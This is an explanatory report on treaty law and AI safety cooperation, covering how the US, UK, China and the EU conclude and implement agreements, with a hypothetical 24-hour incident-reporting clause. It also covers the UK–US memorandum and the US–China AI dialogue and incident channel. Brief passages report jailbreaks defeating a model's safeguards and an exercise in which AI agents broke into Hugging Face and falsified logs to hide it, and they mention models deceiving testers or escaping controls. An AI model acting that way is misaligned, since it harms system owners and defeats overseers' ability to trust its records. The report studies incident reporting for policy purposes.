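# Binding Agreements Between Two Governments as a Basis for AI Safety Cooperation Across Different Legal Systems

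## How two states bind themselves and bring the agreement into their own law

Governments cooperate on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence by testing models together, exchanging research on how these systems fail, and trying to set up channels for warning each other when something goes wrong. Most of this work rests on memoranda of understanding, joint statements and dialogues, which lawyers call non-binding instruments. These commit governments politically, but a government that stops cooperating does not break international law. A binding agreement creates obligations under international law, whatever title the parties give it. States have used such agreements for decades in nuclear trade, aviation safety, access to data and arms control.

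For much of the daily work of AI safety cooperation, a binding agreement may add little to what a memorandum provides. An AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, can swap results with a foreign counterpart under a memorandum, which is quick to make. That speed is a serious advantage in a field where models change within months. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, reproduces a 2025 statement in which the United States praised such instruments for advancing cooperation "with minimal procedural or other requirements".

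But a memorandum does not legally require either state to do what it agreed to, or limit its freedom to withdraw. It also gives neither government a legal reason to ask its legislature for powers over the private firms that build the models. A treaty can do all three in principle. Whether it does so in practice depends partly on the law of treaties, which is much the same for every state, and partly on each party's constitution.

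### The rules that hold between the parties

The basic rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. Its core rules on performance and breach still apply to the United States because they are customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of state practice and applies to states whether or not they join a convention. The International Trade Centre's short guide, also titled *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, describes the convention as a codification of customary law, though this is not accurate for some of the procedural articles.

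Under Article 2 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is a written international agreement between states that is "governed by international law", "whatever its particular designation". Two governments that sign a "memorandum" can therefore be legally bound by it if the wording shows that they meant to be. Careful drafters avoid doubt by stating whether the document is binding. In a 2022 memorandum on solar tariffs, for example, the United States and Canada specified that it "is not binding under international law" (Congressional Research Service, *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements*, 2025).

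The European Union is not a state, so the Vienna Convention does not directly cover its agreements. But Article 3 preserves their legal force, and a parallel treaty, the Centre for International Law's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986), rests on the same principles of free consent and good faith. An agreement between the United States and the European Union can therefore be as binding as one between the United States and the United Kingdom.

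States can choose to give their consent by signature, an exchange of notes or ratification. With ratification, ministers sign first and the state formally consents later, often after a vote in its legislature. In the meantime, a signatory must not defeat the object and purpose of the treaty (Article 18), and the parties can agree to apply some or all of it provisionally (Article 25). Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can commit their states by virtue of their office. Others normally need "full powers", a document authorising them to act. If the director of an AI safety institute signed a treaty without any authority, the signature would have no legal effect until the state confirmed it.

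Once the treaty is in force, the parties must perform it in good faith (Article 26), and neither may use its domestic law to justify failing to do so (Article 27). Article 27 is probably the Convention's most important rule for AI, because private companies own most of the systems that a safety agreement would cover, and a government can control those companies only through domestic law. If its legislature never passes the necessary statute, or a court strikes the statute down, the state is still in breach. The one narrow exception is Article 46, which lets a state challenge its own consent if that consent violated a fundamental domestic rule on who may conclude treaties. The violation must have been "manifest", meaning obvious to any state acting normally and in good faith.

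The rules also restrict withdrawal. A party may withdraw as the treaty provides or with the other party's agreement (Article 54). If the treaty has no exit clause, a party may withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the withdrawing party must give twelve months' notice (Article 56). Article 62 recognises a fundamental change of circumstances as a ground for withdrawal, but only if the parties did not foresee the change and it radically transforms what they still have to do. A government would rarely succeed in arguing that AI had changed too much for the agreement to still make sense, because governments that sign an AI agreement know the technology will change.

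A material breach by one party to a bilateral treaty entitles the other to terminate the treaty or suspend all or part of it (Article 60). A breach is material if it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. If that purpose is early warning of AI incidents, concealing a major incident would be a material breach, but sending a report six hours late probably would not. The procedure is slow. The injured party must notify the other and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for an objection (Article 65). If the other party objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement. Article 66 offers conciliation after a further twelve months, but it does not apply between China and the United States, because China excluded that article when it joined the Convention and the United States never joined. Two governments that want a faster response to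 a hidden AI incident should write one into their agreement, as Article 60 permits. They should also complain promptly, because a party that knows of a breach and carries on as before can lose the right to invoke it (Article 45).

An agreement between states is enforceable in the sense that, when one party breaks it, the other can lawfully protest, suspend or terminate the agreement, or take proportionate countermeasures, which means withholding something else that it owes. It can go to an international court only if both sides have accepted that court's jurisdiction. Ratification is worth the trouble even where enforcement depends on good faith, at least for agreements on AI. The dissenting opinion in *Consumers Union v. Kissinger*, a 1974 American case about limits on steel imports, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, conceded that many international agreements depend on good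 faith for their enforcement but denied that this made them any less solemn. A government can lawfully stop sending reports under a memorandum without explanation, but a treaty obliges it to keep sending them, and if it stops, the other side may respond with measures that would otherwise be unlawful.

### The United States

In American law the word "treaty" has a narrower meaning. An Article II treaty, named after that article of the Constitution, needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present before the president may ratify it. Every other binding agreement is an executive agreement. The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments*, an extract from the American Law Institute's 2026 draft restatement of US foreign relations law, treats the two as having the same status under international law. A foreign government therefore need not care which kind Washington uses,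 so long as the result is binding.

The United States has long made most of its international agreements as executive agreements. According to figures The ALI Adviser cites, it concluded 11,698 of them between 1939 and 1989, compared with 702 Article II treaties. Most executive agreements rest on an act of Congress, which either authorises the president in advance or approves the text afterwards. Some rest on an earlier Article II treaty, and a small share rest on the president's constitutional powers alone. From 1946 to 1972, 88.3 per cent of all international agreements had at least a partial basis in statute, while 5.5 per cent rested solely on the president's powers.

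Agreements the president makes on sole authority are the contested ones. Recent examples listed by the Congressional Research Service include a security agreement with Ukraine and agreements with Italy and Estonia on protecting classified information. The Supreme Court has upheld such agreements where they settled claims against foreign governments, but courts have otherwise said little about the limits of the president's power. That power is most doubtful over commerce, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate it. In 1953 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an executive agreement on potato imports for this reason, though the Congressional Research Service notes that the court had another ground and may not have needed this one.

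An AI agreement under which two governments only exchange information is much like the agreements on classified information. One that sets duties for companies selling AI services across borders is much closer to the potato agreement. If a president concluded it alone, the other party could be fairly confident that it bound the United States under international law, because a limit that American lawyers themselves dispute is hardly "manifest" under Article 46. The greater risk is that the president might be unable to carry it out.

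The reason is the rule on self-execution. A treaty provision is self-executing if domestic courts can apply it without an implementing law. An implementing law is a statute or regulation that turns the state's international obligation into duties for agencies, firms or persons. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated a treaty on consular relations by failing to inform 51 Mexican nationals of their rights, and that American courts must review their convictions. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum stating that the United States would comply by having state courts give effect to the ruling. José Medellín, one of the 51, was on death row in Texas and relied on the ruling and the memorandum to seek review of his conviction, but the Texas court rejected his request.

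The Supreme Court agreed with Texas, which executed Medellín five months later. The justices accepted that the ruling created an international obligation for the United States. But a treaty becomes domestic law only if Congress has implemented it, or if the treaty itself conveys an intention that it be self-executing and the United States ratified it on that basis. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. The justices read this as a promise of future action by the political branches, with no immediate effect in court. They also held that the president could not make such a treaty domestic law on his own, because that is the job of Congress.

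The case shows how enforceability between states differs from domestic enforceability, which is whether a state's own courts and agencies can make firms and officials comply. Mexico had a binding judgment from the highest international court and an American president who wanted to honour it, but neither could make a Texas court comply. An AI agreement that relied on the president's word to bind developers would have the same weakness.

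### The United Kingdom

British governments make treaties under the royal prerogative, the inherited powers of the Crown that ministers now exercise. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, a minister must lay a treaty before both Houses of Parliament, and the government may ratify it once 21 sitting days have passed without a resolution against it. If the House of Commons objects, the minister can lay a statement explaining why the treaty should still be ratified. This starts another 21 sitting days in which the Commons can object again, and the process can in principle repeat indefinitely. If only the House of Lords objects, the government can ratify the treaty once the minister has explained why it should.

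This is a weak check. The Act does not guarantee a debate or a vote in either House, it has an exception for urgent cases, and it does not cover agreements that take effect on signature. In January 2024 the Lords voted that the government should not yet ratify its asylum treaty with Rwanda, but the government ratified it in April.

The United Kingdom has a dualist system, in which a treaty has no domestic effect until a domestic law gives it one. The House of Lords, then the highest court, confirmed this in 1989 in litigation over the collapse of the International Tin Council, and the Supreme Court repeated it in the first *Miller* case of 2017, on leaving the EU. Ministers can make treaties without a vote in Parliament, so if treaties changed the law by themselves, ministers could legislate alone. British governments therefore normally get the implementing law through Parliament before they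 ratify. Otherwise the country might be in breach from the first day, and Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would prevent it from using its own law as a justification.

### China

The *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties), adopted by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC) in 1990, sets out China's procedure, which depends on an agreement's subject and on what the parties agree. The State Council, China's central government, concludes treaties. The NPC Standing Committee, which legislates between the yearly sessions of the full congress, decides whether to ratify "treaties and important agreements". Under Article 7, these include political treaties, boundary and extradition agreements, agreements inconsistent with Chinese law, and any agreement that the parties make subject to ratification. Some other agreements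 need only State Council approval (Article 8), and the rest go on file (Article 9). A ministry can conclude an agreement in its own name on matters within its powers.

Under Article 13 of China's treaty law, the Chinese and foreign-language texts of a bilateral treaty are normally equally authentic, so a term such as "serious incident" has to mean the same thing in both languages. The parties can agree that a text in a third language will prevail if they disagree. Under Article 19, China leaves an agreement by the same procedure it used to enter it. American practice is looser. Presidents often claim the power to withdraw from executive agreements on their own, according to The ALI Adviser.

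The 1990 law seems likely to stay unchanged for now. The NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for the year, *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists 34 bills for deliberation and a smaller number of projects in preparation, and neither list includes a revision of the treaty law. But State Council regulations in force since January 2023 contain a step that a reader of the 1990 law would miss. According to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022), officials must report treaties that involve vital national interests to the Central Committee of the Communist Party before China concludes them. A binding AI agreement with the United States would almost certainly have to be reported. The regulations also set time limits for the various state bodies and deny local governments any treaty power unless the Constitution, a law or the State Council grants it, according to the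 summary in China Justice Observer's *Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties (2022)*.

How treaties rank against other Chinese law is only partly settled. The Constitution has no provision on it. Under the 2023 Law on Foreign Relations, treaties must not contravene the Constitution, and Mo (2025), in *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China*, calls this the first explicit recognition of that hierarchy in a Chinese statute. In December 2023, the Supreme People's Court reaffirmed that treaties prevail over domestic law in foreign-related civil and commercial cases (China Justice Observer, 2024). Outside those cases, no general rule determines whether a treaty or a statute prevails. This gap includes administrative law, which would govern a duty on AI developers to report to the state. In practice, a Chinese agency would want a domestic regulation to cite.

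### The European Union

The EU concludes agreements under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive, recommends negotiations. The Council, which represents the member governments, authorises them and later decides whether to sign and conclude the agreement, usually by qualified majority. The European Parliament must consent to several kinds of agreement, including those in fields where it makes law jointly with the Council, such as AI regulation.

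Article 218 also allows a member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission to ask the EU's Court of Justice in advance whether a planned agreement is compatible with the EU treaties. If the Court finds that it is not, the agreement cannot enter into force unless it or the treaties are amended. In 2017 the Court rejected a draft agreement with Canada on airline passenger data because it did not sufficiently protect privacy, and the negotiators had to start again.

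An agreement that the EU has concluded binds the EU institutions and all the member states. EU courts treat it as part of EU law and rank it above ordinary EU legislation. A private party can rely on a provision directly only if it is clear, precise and unconditional. The greater complication is competence, meaning which matters the member states have handed over to the EU. National security remains with the member states. If an agreement covers matters that belong to both levels, the states may have to ratify it alongside the EU, each under its own constitution.

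### Where the systems differ

A treaty that commits a government to regulate AI companies will need an implementing law, even in a legal system that is open to treaties in principle. Regulating companies requires detailed rules on who reports, to whom and under what penalty, and treaties rarely contain them. The United Kingdom and the EU seem to take opposite approaches to how a treaty enters domestic law, but this difference therefore matters less for AI safety than it might appear.

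A more practical difference is how much power each state has over private developers. The British Parliament can impose almost any duty by statute. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Chinese regulators can act through administrative measures without waiting for a statute, and companies have little room to resist. American agencies need authority from Congress, and companies can challenge agency actions in court, including on free speech grounds. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that parts of a California law requiring social media companies to report on their content moderation were probably unconstitutional.

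The systems also differ in who can check the executive, and here the gap between China and the other three is widest. If an American, British or European government quietly ignored its obligations, legislators, courts, journalists or former employees of the developers might reveal it. Such disclosures are not certain, least of all where governments classify the information, but they would give a treaty partner evidence it did not have to collect itself. In China the State Council and the Party supervise the bodies that would perform the agreement, and no independent court or opposition can force a disclosure. Washington would learn of a Chinese failure to report through its own intelligence or through whatever verification the agreement provided. (Verification is the gathering of evidence by which one party judges whether the other is complying.) Domestic enforceability may even be stronger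 in China, because a developer will probably obey an order, but outsiders cannot easily see whether anyone gave the order.

### A 24-hour reporting clause in four systems

An AI safety agreement might include the clause "each party shall report a serious AI incident within 24 hours and require its developers to report to it". Officials can keep the first promise, to report to the other government, without any new law, as long as they have the information and no secrecy rule prevents them from sharing it. The second promise, to make developers report to their own government, needs the force of domestic law.

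The wording needs work before anyone could apply it. If a developer has 24 hours to tell its government, and the government has 24 hours to tell its partner, it is unclear whether the second period starts when the developer learns of the incident or when the government does. "Its developers" is also unclear. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American parent company, so both governments could claim it, or each could leave it to the other. "Serious AI incident" also needs a definition that makes clear whether a dangerous failure inside a laboratory counts if it harms nobody.

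In the United States, the president could plausibly promise government-to-government reports on his own authority, but the promise to require reports from developers needs action by Congress. The clause could go to the Senate as an Article II treaty, but a court would very likely read "shall ... require its developers" as the Supreme Court read "undertakes to comply", as a promise of later legislation, so a statute would still have to follow. A simpler route would be a single act of Congress that approved the agreement, imposed the duty on developers and named an agency to receive the reports. Such an act needs only ordinary majorities in both houses, though a filibuster can raise the number of votes needed in the Senate to 60. The Congressional Research Service notes that the fast-track procedure, which protected trade agreements from filibusters, expired in 2021.

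A president might try to bypass Congress by stretching an existing statute. A partial precedent dates from October 2023, when President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which shows how little a foreign partner could rely on such a basis. California passed an incident-reporting law in 2025 that generally requires reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those reports go to public authorities in the United States, and the state law does not require them to be passed to a foreign government.

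The United Kingdom would need few approvals to ratify the treaty but substantial legislation to carry it out. The government would sign the treaty, lay it before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and ratify it. But no British statute places a general duty on AI developers to report incidents, and the AI Security Institute depends on their voluntary cooperation. An Act of Parliament would have to create the duty, define the incidents and provide penalties, and the government could not responsibly ratify the treaty until that Act passed.

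In China, the parties have some influence over the level of approval an agreement needs. Without a ratification clause, State Council approval may be enough, or even registration if the agreement is between ministries. With one, the agreement goes to the Standing Committee under Article 7, and under Article 19 China would need the same body's approval to withdraw. An American or European negotiator who wants a stronger commitment should ask for that clause. The Standing Committee would also have to decide whether the reports conflicted with existing law, such as the law on state secrets.

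China could adopt the new rules quickly. Since November 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China has required network operators to report significant cybersecurity incidents within as little as four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. This duty may not cover a model that deceives its testers or escapes its controls without causing a cybersecurity incident, but the State Council or the regulator could extend it by regulation. A full AI statute is further off. The NPC Standing Committee lists legislation on the healthy development of AI only among the projects for research and drafting, to be deliberated if circumstances allow.

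The EU would need a Council mandate, the Parliament's consent and a Council decision to conclude the agreement. It already has the most law in place. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and providers of high-risk systems will have up to 15 days in ordinary cases. Neither rule guarantees a report within 24 hours, so the Parliament and the Council would probably have to amend the Act. The Act also excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. If the clause covered those systems too, the member states would have to join the agreement, and ratification by all 27 could take years. A sensible draft would leave military systems out or deal with them separately.

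Any of these governments could impose the 24-hour duty on its developers without an international agreement, if its legislature approved. The duty takes domestic effect through the implementing law, which could accompany either a memorandum or a treaty. The choice between them matters if a later government repeals that law or stops enforcing it. Under a memorandum, this is a domestic decision and the partner has no legal remedy, whereas under a treaty, repeal puts the state in breach unless it has first withdrawn with proper notice, and the partner may stop sending its own reports in response. That response would work against the purpose of an early-warning agreement, because it would leave both states less informed.

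## Present AI safety cooperation: the UK–US and US–China arrangements

The United States cooperates on AI safety with the United Kingdom and China under non-binding arrangements. The US and UK have a memorandum under which two government testing bodies have examined models together. The arrangements with China consist of a few sentences that each government published separately, an agreement to hold talks, and a plan for a warning channel whose rules neither side has made public.

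### The UK–US memorandum

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park. On 1 April 2024 the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding. Under it, the institutes would develop a common approach to testing models, share information about what models can do and how they fail, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, and explore staff exchanges. The ministers wrote that the two sides "intend" to do these things, which is the usual wording in a non-binding instrument. The memorandum took effect immediately, without a vote in either legislature.

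Joint testing followed within eight months. The institutes published results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 in December. They had tested both models before release to see whether they could help with biological research, cyberattacks and software development. The American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) defeated Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases, and that o1 solved 45 per cent of their cyber challenges, against 35 per cent for the best earlier model they compared it with. The test on a publicly accessible model, Meta's Llama 3.1, was an exercise that the two institutes led with their counterpart in Singapore for a new international network of such bodies.

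This cooperation depended on the companies' consent. The American institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to their models before release. If either company had refused, the memorandum would not have helped, because neither government had a law that could compel access. A treaty without an implementing law would not have changed that.

Much less is publicly known about the exchange of staff. The two governments promised it again in 2025, which suggests they had done little of it by then.

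In 2025 both institutes received new names and narrower remits. In February the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on national security threats and crime, leaving out bias and freedom of speech. In June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented this as a move away from regulation. Both institutes continued their technical work. OpenAI reported in September that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that the British institute had looked for ways around the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

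That same month, during President Trump's state visit, the two governments signed another memorandum, the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. In it they refer to the two institutes by their new names and promise that the institutes will exchange staff and work more closely on standards and on understanding the most advanced models. This memorandum is also non-binding, and the governments made its operation depend on progress with a separate trade deal. In December 2025 Washington used it as leverage by suspending work on it, reportedly out of frustration over matters such as Britain's digital services tax and its food standards. The dispute did not oblige the two institutes to stop working together, and neither government seems to have formally ended the 2024 memorandum. That earlier agreement therefore remains nominally in place, although both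 institutes have since changed their names and purposes.

The UK–US arrangement provides evidence both for and against non-binding instruments. Cooperation lasted through a change of governing party in both countries, which sceptics of memoranda might not have expected, because technical staff on each side found it useful and it cost little. But the two governments set up no standing joint committee to settle questions about the arrangement, so each could redefine the work by reorganising its own institute. Britain also had no legal grounds to complain when the US government tied AI cooperation to a dispute about food. A treaty would not have prevented the dispute, but it would have made suspending cooperation harder to justify.

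### Geneva and Lima

The United States and China began with much less trust. At their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American side, and a Chinese foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese side. They issued no joint statement. Afterwards, the Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

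The two governments held no second round of AI talks before Biden left office. They had never agreed on a timetable, so neither broke a commitment by letting the talks lapse. China had also shown that it would use dialogue as leverage. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

The most specific result of the Biden period came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting that describe this point in closely matching terms. The two leaders also agreed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

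The United States had already committed itself, in the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy, to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Lima mattered because China said the same thing publicly and at the highest level. But neither side accepted any means of verification, and "human control" could describe very different systems. A president who has ten minutes to act on a software-generated warning is formally in control, though he may have little basis for doubting it. The two governments never said whether the affirmation covered early warning as well as the final order.

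### The dialogue and the incident channel of 2026

AI returned to the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The two heads of state agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai said the meeting had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two governments. In the United States, Stanford's DigiChina project was more cautious, describing the promise of the newly announced channels as uncertain in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

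The dialogue got a name and a date in September, when Xi went to Washington. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on an incident channel in talks with Chinese officials. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. Each government then published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes the AI passages from both accounts, which differ in the following ways.

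| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

Apart from these points, the passages match almost word for word. In both, the purpose of the dialogue is to exchange views on risks and benefits. Officials probably negotiated a common text, and each government then substituted its own term.

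President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explained. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". It continued to write "AI" in its own documents.

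This hardly matters in a press release, since both governments evidently mean the same technology, but it would matter in a treaty. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. A government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure could argue that the system involved was far below that level, so no "SI incident" had occurred. The negotiators would therefore have to agree on one definition and put it in both language versions.

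#### What would trigger an alert

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel and what notifications each side would give the other. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* collected specialists' suggestions for filling this gap.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on incidents that do grave damage to people, property or the economy. One example would be a hospital that has to close because an AI system attacked its computers by accident.

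These thresholds would produce quite different channels. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and tried to conceal what they had done by falsifying logs. Triolo's test would have called for an alert to Beijing, because the agents entered systems in one of the two countries without permission. Chan's might not have, unless someone showed that the economic harm was serious. Yet another government could learn from the incident how agents behave when they escape their limits, regardless of how much the victim lost. A harm-based threshold would keep the number of alerts manageable, but it would filter out near misses.

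Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, made another distinction, between accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel seems much better suited to accidents. A government would not report an attack by its own services, and if it suspected the other government of one, it could make that accusation through existing diplomatic channels. Bessent has himself complained of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use. If such complaints come to dominate the channel, officials may become less willing to use it to admit their own accidents.

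#### Who would answer

Neither government appears to have said publicly which office will staff the channel. VOA quoted Triolo as saying that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work through the existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Both governments would first need domestic systems that require major companies to report serious incidents, and then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Sisson added that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

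Triolo's order of steps is important because officials can share only what they know, and no US federal statute requires developers to tell the government about a dangerous failure. If OpenAI or Anthropic kept an incident to itself, American officials might have nothing to send through the channel. Bessent has led on the subject so far, but his department, the Treasury, does not test AI models. CAISI does, and it is part of the Commerce Department. Someone would have to decide during an incident whether CAISI staff could speak directly to their Chinese counterparts.

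A channel also works only if both governments are willing to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers and China declined. Commentators have compared the US–China AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow set up channels of that kind through signed agreements, but the United States and China have published no comparable agreement for AI.

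The US and Chinese governments can commit to a document when they want one. At the same summit, their militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that, despite the lack of major breakthroughs, analysts saw value in such steps because they created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. For AI, the governments announced a dialogue and a channel but no working group.

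#### Whether the November exchange took place

About a week before Trump and Xi met again, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that work on the dialogue had begun. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he said that the two countries "are establishing" a direct channel for prompt warnings and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, though most of this had not yet happened.

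The leaders met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and should ensure that it always remains under human control. In an interview on his return, Bessent presented an understanding on military AI as a main result of the trip. Neither Xinhua's account nor Reuters' report of the interview mentions a round of the dialogue, and Xinhua's account also doesn't mention progress on the channel.

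Whether the exchange took place therefore depends on what counts as one. The Korea Times had read the American fact sheet in September as referring to the leaders' meeting. On that reading, the two governments kept their commitment, because the leaders met in November and talked about AI. If "exchange" meant a session of officials with an agenda, as in Geneva, there is no public sign that it happened. Governments can easily leave this question open when they commit only to "exchange views". The two governments may also have met in private, which would be reasonable for a first discussion of security failures, but then neither legislature nor the public can tell whether the dialogue is working.

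The United States and China have a joint body for trade of the kind that AI cooperation lacks. The Board of Trade, which they chartered in May, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to China's Commerce Ministry. It already has a working group on agriculture, which was to meet soon afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. It probably helps that tariffs are easier to negotiate than security failures at AI companies, and that farmers and exporters press both governments for results. In Shenzhen the leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, which could include a timetable for the AI dialogue.

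### The understanding on human control of military AI

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached a further understanding. In one version, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In another, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

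These are two different rules. The first would cover every engagement by a machine, including some that the United States already allows. For instance, the Phalanx gun on American warships can fire at an incoming missile without a person choosing the target, because a person would be too slow. The second covers only the decision to begin something large and does not limit how much software may do after the operation starts. It also requires only that a human be "involved", which is a weaker standard than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima, because an officer who approves a machine's list of targets without time to examine it is still involved.

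VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government included the agreement in a written statement after the talks. Xi's published remark about keeping AI under human control was general and did not mention the armed forces. The public evidence for the understanding is therefore the word of one American minister, who was not speaking from a text. He may well be right about what the leaders said, but neither Chinese nor American officers could look up what their presidents had accepted.

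VOA also quoted Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, as saying that the Chinese military wants to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. Liao warned that unless someone clearly defines which decisions humans must make, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. A general principle would do little to prevent this, because the commanders would sincerely believe they were following it.

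An oral understanding like this could in principle bind the two states. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers only written agreements, but its Article 3 preserves the legal force of unwritten ones. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat in conversation. But this understanding is almost certainly political rather than legally binding, because there is no sign that Trump and Xi meant to create a legal obligation. Bessent's two formulations also differ enough that it is hard to say what that obligation would be.

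### What American law requires of informal agreements

Whether an agreement is binding also matters inside the United States. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the executive to tell Congress about international agreements it makes without the Senate. For fifty years, an administration could avoid the Act by calling its agreement non-binding. Congress closed much of that gap in December 2022 with amendments that took effect in September 2023.

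At least once a month, the State Department must now send Congress the texts of new international agreements and of every "qualifying non-binding instrument", and it must publish most of them. An instrument qualifies if it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on American foreign policy, or if the chair or the senior opposition member of the Senate or House foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. The Act excludes non-binding instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies.

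The September outcome on AI seems to meet the first test easily. It creates a standing dialogue and a security channel with the main rival of the United States, and the White House presented it as an achievement of a state visit. It is unclear whether an "instrument" exists, since neither government has published anything the two leaders signed. The close match between the two texts suggests that officials agreed on wording in a document. If they did, that document is probably the instrument the Act covers. An agency that concludes a qualifying instrument must give the text to the State Department within 15 days, so the Treasury would have that duty if its officials made the deal.

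Congress would probably have no right to see the terms of the planned military memorandum on crisis communication, because the Pentagon would conclude it under its own authorities. If the two governments moved their AI incident channel into that memorandum, which would be sensible because soldiers already staff crisis lines, Congress could lose its right to see the channel's terms.

How the Act applies to the November understanding is less clear. The Act has long required officials to put oral international agreements into writing so that Congress can have a text, but it uses "international agreement" to mean a binding one. Officials would therefore have to write down the understanding if it bound the United States. The duty probably does not cover an oral agreement that is merely political, because the amendments extended the duty to report to non-binding instruments but did not clearly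 extend the duty to write. One could argue that the duty does apply, since Congress cannot receive the text of a significant non-binding instrument unless a text exists, and exempting oral ones would reward governments for writing nothing down. A committee chair could still write to the State Department to ask about the understanding, and even a reply that no text exists would be informative.

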